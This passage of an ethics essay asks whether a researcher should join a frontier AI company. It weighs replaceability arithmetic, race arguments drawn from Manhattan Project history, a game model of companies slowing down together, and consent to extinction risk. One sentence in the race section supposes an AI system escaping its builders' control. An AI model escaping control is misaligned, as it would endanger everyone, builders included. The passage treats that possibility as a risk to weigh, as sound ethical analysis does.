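E is the effect of one's own work in the job, p is the probability that the employer would otherwise have filled it, R is the effect the replacement would have had there, and D is the change in what the replacement does elsewhere.

Let one unit be a one-in-a-million change in the chance of human extinction, equivalent to 8,000 expected lives. Suppose Ruth's work would raise the risk by 10 units. The next candidate is less careful and would raise it by 12, and there is a 90 percent chance that the company would hire that candidate if Ruth refused the job. These figures are only illustrative. The two columns below differ in where the candidate goes if Ruth takes the job, and positive numbers mean less risk.

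| | Candidate leaves AI | Candidate joins a rival company |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's effect (E) | −10 | −10 |
| Probability of filling the post (p) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Replacement's effect in the post (R) | −12 | −12 |
| Change in the replacement's effect elsewhere (D) | 0 | −7.2 |
| Ruth's contribution (C) | +0.8 | −6.4 |

If the candidate leaves AI, C = −10 − (0.9 × −12) + 0 = +0.8, so Ruth saves 6,400 lives in expectation by taking the job. Suppose instead that the candidate joins a rival company and their work there raises the risk by 8 units. There is a 10 percent chance that the candidate would have joined the rival even if Ruth had refused, so her decision accounts for only 90 percent of that effect, and D = 0.9 × −8 = −7.2. Her contribution becomes 0.8 − 7.2 = −6.4, an expected loss of 51,200 lives.

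The result depends on where the candidate goes instead. Ruth's small advantage over the candidate disappears if the candidate adds about 0.9 units of risk elsewhere. A skilled pretraining researcher who misses out on one job at a frontier company has a good chance of finding another.

The candidate Ruth displaces may take a post at a rival company that would have gone to a third person, who then goes somewhere else. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the iteration effect and argued that a proper analysis has to consider every step in the chain. The final effect depends on whether the field gains a researcher. It does if companies have more posts than good candidates. If they have a fixed number of posts and plenty of applicants, Ruth's arrival eventually pushes someone out of the field.

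Ruth also needs to do the same calculation for the nonprofit. If her safety work there would reduce the risk by 2 units on balance, it would beat even the favourable result at the company.

### Why 80,000 Hours discounts replaceability

In its early days, 80,000 Hours used replaceability to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for oversimplifying the idea. Its later guide to frontier AI companies gives the argument little weight, for reasons that concern different parts of the formula.

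Hiring selects for ability, though imperfectly, so 80,000 Hours treats an offer as evidence that Ruth would do the work better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better means doing more harm. George's case is unusual because the older chemist wants him partly for his lack of zeal. If Ruth's replacement would add 8 units of risk in the post instead of 12, her contribution is −2.8 even when the replacement then leaves AI.

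Talent also seems scarce. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that these companies can't find as many good people as they want. If so, the company might leave Ruth's post empty if she refused, or hire the other candidate even if she accepted. Ruth can look for evidence of this by asking the company what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggests. If the team has been trying to fill the post for months, she is harder to replace than she assumed.

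80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. A commenter on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* objects that this difficulty doesn't justify assuming that taking a job adds one whole worker. The commenter would start from the simple economic answer, which is roughly that an extra applicant raises total employment by less than one person.

That is a fair correction to the size of the estimate, but the argument still fails. If Ruth and the other candidate would do equal harm, and her arrival adds half a researcher to the field, then her taking the job still adds half the harm one researcher would do. Replaceability can make her net effect beneficial only if the person she keeps out would have done more harm than she does.

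### When AI systems do the research

If Ruth's post stayed empty, AI agents might do some of her work anyway. As of 2026, agents write most of Anthropic's new code and put in more workdays than people do in OpenAI's research organisation.

Suppose agents could take over 60 percent of what each researcher contributes. Every effect in the formula would then shrink by 60 percent but keep its sign. Ruth's contribution if the candidate joins a rival, for example, would go from −6.4 to about −2.6. Automation of this kind equally weakens the moral case against taking a harmful job and the case for taking a beneficial one. It would also reduce the staff's bargaining power.

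The same trend could also make each researcher matter more, because agents now help carry out the experiments a researcher chooses. At OpenAI's mid-August rate of 3.1 agent workdays for every human one, someone who works for one day directs 4.1 workdays of effort, counting their own. If the agents' days were worth as much as Ruth's and would otherwise go unused, her effects would be about four times as large. That is probably an overestimate, because agents run on scarce chips that the company could give to another researcher. Ruth's contribution would then depend on how her choice of experiments differed from that person's.

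In Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors, agents far outperformed two human researchers on a well-defined task, but people still had to decide which task was worth doing and whether to trust the result.

That experiment concerned safety research, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining, but it gives Ruth a reason to ask how much of the job is writing code and how much is choosing what to try. The more of it is choosing, the harder she would be to replace, and the more it matters whether she would choose more carefully than the other candidate. If her improvements also led to better research agents, her effect would include some of the work those agents did later.

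### Doing wrong because others would

People who accept moral constraints may think this arithmetic is irrelevant. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting someone just before a hitman would have. Most theories that accept constraints say this would be wrong, even though the victim would have died anyway. Glover named a similar principle after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to dominate the world, but without his help.

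Williams's other famous example is harder than the hitman case, where shooting first helps nobody. Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to execute twenty people. The captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. The captives are begging him to accept. Even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, although he objected to how obvious utilitarians found the answer. Glover imagined Jim refusing because he had read an interesting article by Williams and wanted to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen more people would die.

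MacAskill uses Oskar Schindler to make the same point about jobs. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argues that anyone who objects to such work because it harms people has to explain why Schindler acted well.

A constraint can survive these cases if it allows exceptions. Jim's shot makes nobody worse off, since the man he kills would have died anyway, and it saves nineteen people standing in front of him. Schindler helped the German war effort, but he also saved a known group of people. George's refusal also makes things worse, because a more eager chemist takes the post, but nobody can say by how much or for whom. Williams asked how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present.

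Ruth's case resembles Jim's in that everyone at risk would have some reason to want her to take the job, provided she really lowered the risk of extinction. MacAskill points out that a job which reduces total harm may still shift some of it onto different people. For example, a financial trader who avoids the most damaging trades could hurt people whom the replacement would have left alone. Extinction, by contrast, would kill everyone, whoever had trained the model, so lowering the risk would make each person alive slightly safer.

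But unlike Jim, Ruth doesn't know what will happen if she refuses. Williams accepted that the more horrible an act is, the more certain its good result has to be. Ruth's case for joining rests on a gain of 0.8 units, which becomes a loss if the other candidate finds similar work at a rival company. That gain is too uncertain to justify helping with a training run she believes is reckless.

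## Building it before a worse actor does

Ruth's employer can make the older chemist's argument too. If it stopped training frontier models, its managers might say, a less careful company would take the lead. This is the race argument, which says that building a dangerous technology is justified because a worse actor would otherwise build it first. It depends on four claims:

1. A worse actor will build the technology if we don't. "Worse" may mean malicious or just less careful.
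2. Building it first lets us prevent the harm, or at least reduce it.
3. Our own effort doesn't create the race, or speed it up enough to cancel that benefit.
4. We will stop when the reason lapses, for example because the rival has given up.

The last claim is a promise and the others are predictions. People can have good reason to believe a prediction that turns out to be false, so what they knew at the time matters as well as what was true.

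### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of this argument. In 1939 Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. Einstein (1939) wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He suggested a link with a Berlin institute that employed a senior German official's son and was repeating American work on uranium. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the two physicists also wanted Roosevelt to appoint someone to deal with the scientists, and indirectly asked for money. The letter reached Roosevelt that October.

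This was thin evidence of a German bomb programme, but it was reasonable to take the possibility seriously. German scientists had made the discoveries the field was based on, and few people expected Hitler to hold back such a weapon if he had one.

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who helped discover nuclear fission, had fled Germany in 1938 because of her Jewish descent and had as much reason as anyone to fear a Nazi victory. But when the Allies invited her to join the Manhattan Project, she refused, saying, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service dates this to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* gives 1943, citing Ruth Sime's biography. The later date fits better because she was invited to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, which opened in 1943.

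Meitner's refusal didn't depend on what Germany was doing, and it was compatible with thinking the bomb could do some good. Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner* quotes a radio interview from 9 August 1945 in which she hoped the bomb would help to end the war. A person can accept every claim in the race argument and still decline to do the work herself, as someone with George's convictions might.

### Rotblat's departure

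Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, accepted the race argument and joined Los Alamos in early 1944. He wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use one. *Rotblat Account* gives his own story, from an article he published in 1985. At a dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, the project's head, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because Soviet soldiers were then dying in their thousands fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race between East and West.

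The Nuclear Museum explains that Germany had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, and that it never set up an industrial programme. The Allies found proof of this only in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, in documents captured at Strasbourg. That is how Samuel Goudsmit recalled it in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Goudsmit led the scientific side of the Alsos Mission, which followed the advancing armies to investigate German research.

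Rotblat asked to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, and their chief conceded that it was worthless but ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany. He said the reason they gave most often for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the test confirmed the calculations before debating the bomb's use. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how their work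 would be used.

Historians dispute how far conscience explains Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed him out. French scientists working for the Allies wanted to go home and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist, which caused a quarrel between the Americans and the British. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and his wife was trapped in Poland. He had warned readers that he was leaving out personal matters that might be important.

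The timing also complicates the story. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the remark that shocked him. In a 1998 interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said he had doubted the German threat almost as soon as he saw the size of the American effort, but had stayed on in case Germany found a shortcut. After leaving, he taught nuclear physics to people who would work on Britain's atomic programme. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the true circumstances "far more complicated" than the 1985 account but "no less noble".

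These doubts make Rotblat a weaker example of conscience. They matter less for judging the race argument because, whatever his reasons for leaving, the German threat had disappeared and nearly everyone else kept working.

### What the Chicago scientists asked for

A committee of seven scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago tried to influence what happened next with a secret report, completed on 11 June 1945. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, and Szilard was a member. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) said that fear of a German bomb had been the compelling reason for working so fast. The committee now feared an arms race. It argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet scientists already understood the basic facts, and that the United States could not corner the world's uranium. It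 also argued that having more bombs than an enemy would not prevent a surprise attack on American cities.

The committee expected the race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could use the bomb with international approval.

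The committee argued that even if no agreement was possible and a race was certain, America should delay revealing the bomb, because rivals would learn from an early attack on Japan that it worked. So a sudden attack was probably a mistake whether or not an agreement was possible.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, but an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four senior scientists advising the government, among them Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then rejected the idea of a demonstration, writing that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

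Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first test. He and 69 others asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard had originally wanted to rule out using the bomb altogether.

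The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces what happened to Szilard's petition. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. At Oak Ridge, scientists signed readily until the army stopped them. The Chicago copy passed through several officials to Groves, who held it until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as "Secret", and Truman never saw it. Few of the signers worked on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others still objected to the work.

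In July Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory, also polled its scientists in secret. About 250 people worked there, and 150 voted. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at the least cost in Allied lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
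| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

People read these figures in whatever way suited them, as JF Ptak Science Books (2008) remarks. The first three options, which all allowed eventual full use, drew 131 votes (87 percent), but 124 voters (83 percent) chose some kind of demonstration. The most popular option is ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a Japanese target. Only 19 people chose to rule out military use. None of the options was to stop building bombs, although most of these scientists' original reason for building them was gone.

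### Where the argument broke down

The belief that Germany would build an atomic bomb was false by the end of 1942, but the Allies had good reason to hold it until late 1944. Until then, a scientist could defend the work as a precaution, even though the bomb turned out to play no part in defeating Hitler.

The promise to stop failed in December 1944. By then Groves was convinced that Germany had no bomb, and according to Norris he tried to keep the news from spreading so that the scientists would go on working. Many of them can't be blamed for missing evidence that he kept from them. But Groves had never shared their condition for stopping, and their employer wanted the weapon for other purposes, so only individuals who were willing to leave could keep the promise. Japan, which lacked the resources to build a bomb, became the reason to continue, and the Soviet Union could serve as the next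 one. A programme can continue indefinitely in this way if it can always name a new rival.

The Manhattan Project may also have created the later arms race, though this is less certain. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, close to the committee's shortest estimate. Soviet physicists had understood the principle since 1940 and might eventually have built a bomb without an American example. But the project proved that a bomb could be built, and in the next decade the two countries raced to develop the hydrogen bomb.

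### A careful company at the frontier

A frontier AI company knows it has rivals because they sell competing products. For AI, the harder part of the race argument is showing that the rivals are worse and that getting ahead of them would reduce the harm.

Carlsmith makes a careful case for Anthropic. He includes the benefits that 80,000 Hours described, such as setting standards and giving credible warnings, and adds support for suitable regulation as another. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and expects the good to outweigh the harm it does by adding to the race. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future, though he admits he is less sure of this than he would like.

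Carlsmith also holds that only the prospect of others building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) could justify trying to build it. On that view, a company would lose its justification if it refused a real chance to stop everyone, including itself, from building superintelligence.

Dario Amodei defends Anthropic's pace by describing a "race to the top", in which other companies adopt safety techniques developed by the leading one. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on a former employee's criticism, includes this defence. The idea is plausible for techniques that also improve products, since rivals have a commercial reason to copy them. But if a precaution is burdensome, a rival may gain an advantage by not taking it.

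American companies also argue that China must not be the first to reach recursive self-improvement, because that would be an unacceptable geopolitical threat. The argument has force for someone who fears an authoritarian state with overwhelming power, even if American companies are only slightly more careful than Chinese ones. But it justifies an American lead only if the leader can control what it builds. Unlike a bomb kept in a bunker, an AI system that escaped control would endanger its builders too, so being first helps only if the leader uses the extra time to make the system safe.

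Bengio rejects both versions because he thinks neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build such AI safely. In 1946 Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations an American plan to put atomic weapons under international control. Bengio blames the plan's failure on a race that neither side would leave first, and he sees the same danger now. His objection is strongest against a company that claims it alone can be trusted. It doesn't fully answer the argument that, although nobody is ready, the least careful company would do the most harm. Anyone who makes that argument has to show that another competitor makes the outcome safer, even though it also speeds up the race.

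### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left in the summer of 2026, partly because of doubts that the company's existence made the world better. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. According to the letter, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

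Zarkesh doesn't blame this on bad motives. If employees believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh argues that this gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because the more Anthropic trusted OpenAI, the harder it would be for Anthropic to defend its own speed on safety grounds. Individual employees have a similar reason, because they would find it painful to conclude that work they were proud of had done harm.

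The letter's most serious charge is that Anthropic sped up the race. Zarkesh says it did so by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that it also helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones (distillation). If this is right, American companies' hurry has caused some of the Chinese competition that they cite to justify it. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic's hostility towards China and its American rivals has made cooperation harder. As EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises the point, Anthropic's example carries less weight with competitors that don't trust it.

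Zarkesh saw the company's reasoning from the inside, which makes the account of its culture valuable. The claim about acceleration is harder to assess because the letter contains no estimate of how fast OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies would have moved without Anthropic. Zarkesh gives the company much credit for its safety research and work on regulation, and thinks the company could still be a strong influence for good.

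### The pause that Anthropic gave up

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh cites this as a case of safety policy giving way to competition. The decision can be defended with the race argument that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies would overtake it and it would lose its influence over them. But this argument applies whenever rivals are close, which is also when a company is most tempted to take risks. A promise to pause therefore gives the public little protection if it lapses under competitive pressure.

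On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers pointed to the February decision. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

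The race to the top is Anthropic's general answer to the charge that it urges caution while moving fast. The company can also point to sacrifices it has made. By early December, as Zarkesh acknowledges, it had let outside evaluators work inside the company, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These steps are better evidence than statements of concern, because they slowed the company while its rivals were still free to move ahead. They don't restore the commitment it gave up, since the company can end them too when it chooses.

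### When slowing down makes sense

The heads of the leading companies now say they want to slow down together. In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

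People often describe the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither competed. Suppose that the outcomes for a company, A, have these values, with higher numbers being better:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed down.

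Both would gain from mutual restraint, but that alone doesn't make it wise for A to slow down by itself. Let *q* be the chance that the rival slows down if A does, and *r* the chance that it slows down if A races. A can expect 3*q* from slowing down, and 4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r* from racing. Slowing down is better when

3*q* > 1 + 3*r*, which means *q* − *r* > 1/3.

Slowing down is therefore better for A only if it raises the chance that the rival slows down by more than about 33 percentage points. If the rival has a 60 percent chance of slowing down whatever A does, A's expected payoff is 1.8 from slowing down and 2.8 from racing. If the rival's chance is 60 percent when A slows down but 10 percent when A races, A's expected payoff is 1.8 from slowing down and 1.3 from racing. An agreement with inspections and penalties can make slowing down the better choice because each company would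 then slow down if the others did.

Bengio's view of the danger changes the payoffs in the table. If nobody can yet control the most advanced systems, a company that wins the race may be destroyed by what it built. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2 to A instead of 4. Slowing down is then A's best response to a rival that slows down, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Even if A's choice has no effect on the rival, A should slow down if the rival is more likely than not to slow down. Each company mainly needs assurance that the others will slow down too. Franck and colleagues saw the nuclear problem similarly, arguing that only "lack of mutual trust" could prevent an effective agreement.

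OpenAI took a step towards such assurance in November 2026 when it published figures on how well its base models predict unseen text. Companies normally guard these figures because they reveal how fast pretraining is improving. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would reciprocate. He thinks it could help the companies agree on a shared way to set the pace. But the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do, because that also depends on later training and safeguards. OpenAI may also favour a measure that suits its own position.

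A company can test whether its rivals will reciprocate without stopping altogether. Delaying one training run, or publishing one closely guarded set of figures, is a much smaller loss than falling permanently behind, and the company can see how the others respond before doing more. A company that hasn't tried this has a weaker case for racing, because it is assuming the worst about its rivals when it could test their cooperation.

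The result matters to Ruth because her reason for joining might be that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones. Groves's scientists depended on him for news of Germany, and she would depend partly on her managers for news of OpenAI or China. Before accepting the job, she could ask what agreement the company would sign with its rivals. If the rivals later offered to slow down under terms inspectors could check, and her employer refused in order to keep its lead, her reason for being there would be gone, as Rotblat's was in 1944.

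## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed to it

Even a company with a good reason to race would be risking the lives of billions of people outside it. The company's defenders can answer that those people also stand to benefit, and that many of them will die if the benefits come late.

### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He thinks humanity is like a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a roulette player was safe before picking up the gun.

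If superintelligence ended all death, bringing it forward by one hour would save about 7,000 people. That is nearly as many as the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million rise in the chance of extinction. A good pretraining researcher could plausibly bring superintelligence forward by more than an hour, so Ruth can't dismiss this argument.

Bostrom's simplest calculation starts from the roughly 40 years that people alive today have left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching now, compared with never launching, raises life expectancy when

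(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97 percent.

At Ruth's 10 percent risk, people could expect 1,260 years. This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If it added four years, a 10 percent risk would leave people slightly worse off.

Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. Roughly, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who die that year. The best delay, in years, is

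*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose the risk is 10 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The best delay is then zero. If research halves the risk each year, it is about 19 months. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it is about nine years.

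The death rate of 1/40 is too high for this purpose. It implies that 200 million people will die in the next year, but the true number is about 62 million, because most people with decades to live are unlikely to die soon. With the real rate of about 0.8 percent, the best delay in the first example is about four and a half years instead of zero, so the model overstates the case for hurrying.

It also leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom considers the paper mostly an argument for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom himself suggests moving quickly only until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can test the actual system. He adds that his models don't by themselves support any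 particular policy.

### How much risk wealth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. His answer depends on what economists call gamma, a number that describes how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. When gamma is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount of well-being however rich they already are, but when it is 2 or more, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a fixed limit.

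In one of Jones's models, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| Gamma | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
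| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Ruth's 10 percent risk is too high in two of the three cases where AI only makes people richer, but acceptable in all three cases where it also makes them live longer. When gamma is 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7 percent. Longer life changes the result so much because years of life are also what extinction would take away. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life therefore has little reason to accept a 10 percent risk for the sake of growth.

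Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because both give each person the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people see the two as different and would set stricter limits.

### Why a good bet can still wrong people

A heart patient agrees to the risk of an operation, and a surgeon who operated on a conscious patient without asking would wrong that patient even if the odds were excellent. Doctors may treat an unconscious person in an emergency because they can't ask, but most of the people whom AI endangers could say whether they accept the risk.

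People would give different answers if asked to accept this risk. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and Jones also finds that poorer people should accept larger gambles. No company can respect both groups' preferences, because a single launch exposes everyone to the risk.

Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He doesn't believe the medical and economic benefits currently justify it. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research catches up. He joined Anthropic anyway, hoping to improve the outcome given that others would impose the risk regardless.

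Nobody could get consent from all eight billion people, so philosophers have looked for a substitute. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle because of the burden it would place on them. Contractualists compare these objections one person at a time instead of adding them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death.

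Contractualists disagree about when to assess a risk. *Ex ante* contractualists judge it by each person's prospects beforehand, discounting a possible harm by its probability. *Ex post* contractualists judge it by how things turn out, so anyone who suffers the harm has a complaint of full strength, however unlikely the harm was.

Planes very occasionally crash onto houses. Before a crash, each person on the ground faces a tiny risk and benefits from living in a society with aeroplanes, so nobody has much of a complaint. Afterwards someone is dead, and no passenger's wish for a holiday compares with that. The *ex post* view therefore seems to forbid flying, along with driving and most construction. The *ex ante* view avoids this result but can be too permissive. If scientists could cure a common fatal disease by kidnapping one person at random for a lethal experiment, the plan would improve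 everyone's chances of survival before the victim was chosen, but most people would still call it monstrous.

On the *ex ante* view, whether AI's risks can be justified depends heavily on the size of the benefit. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds three years to each life. A 20-year-old with 60 years left could expect 0.9 × 63 = 56.7 years, a loss of 3.3. An 80-year-old with eight years left could expect 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 years, a gain of 1.9. The 20-year-old has the larger complaint because they lose more than the 80-year-old gains, and no number of 80-year-olds could outweigh it. If the system would instead add centuries to everyone's life, both would gain and this objection would mostly disappear.

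The *ex post* view seems to count more heavily against AI, because if everyone dies, everyone has the strongest possible complaint and no one is left who benefited. But people who die of disease during a delay also lose their lives, so to rule out the launch, a contractualist has to add that killing people is worse than failing to save them.

### What makes an imposed risk acceptable

It is acceptable for a parent to drive a child to school, even though this puts the neighbours in slight danger, because the neighbours use the roads too and there is no much safer way to travel that would serve them as well. The state also tests drivers and can ban them, and insurance compensates the people they injure. Frontier AI meets these conditions less well than driving does.

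People everywhere could share the benefits, especially new medicines, but the companies' owners and staff would gain far more than most people, while someone who never uses AI would face the same chance of extinction. The risk also has to be necessary. If a few years of safety research would remove much of the danger, launching before that research is done would impose unnecessary risk, even if the system eventually needs to be built.

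Oversight matters because the people taking a risk are poor judges of whether others should bear it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that it is rational for selfish decision-makers who value their own survival to accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, and wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft. A licence from an elected government isn't everyone's consent, but it would at least take the decision away from those who profit.

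Bengio also calls for compulsory liability insurance. That could help the victims of an AI hacking attack, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Paying people in advance is no more realistic. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. At that rate, compensating every American for such a risk would cost more than the country produces in a year.

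### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project's scientists had to decide whether to risk destroying the world. In 1942 Oppenheimer considered whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the oceans undergo fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. If each reaction released enough heat to start more, fusion would spread around the Earth. Several physicists worked on the problem, including Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists ruled this out well before the first test in July 1945.

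Three of the project's scientists, including Teller, set out the reasoning in a 1946 report. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. The scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone expected. Even so, in their calculations the air always lost energy faster than the reaction produced it, mainly because electrons in hot air radiate energy away. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, and the scientists recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data.

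The best-known figure for an acceptable risk of destroying the Earth is attributed to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Manhattan Project's work in Chicago. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with him, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. She reported him saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

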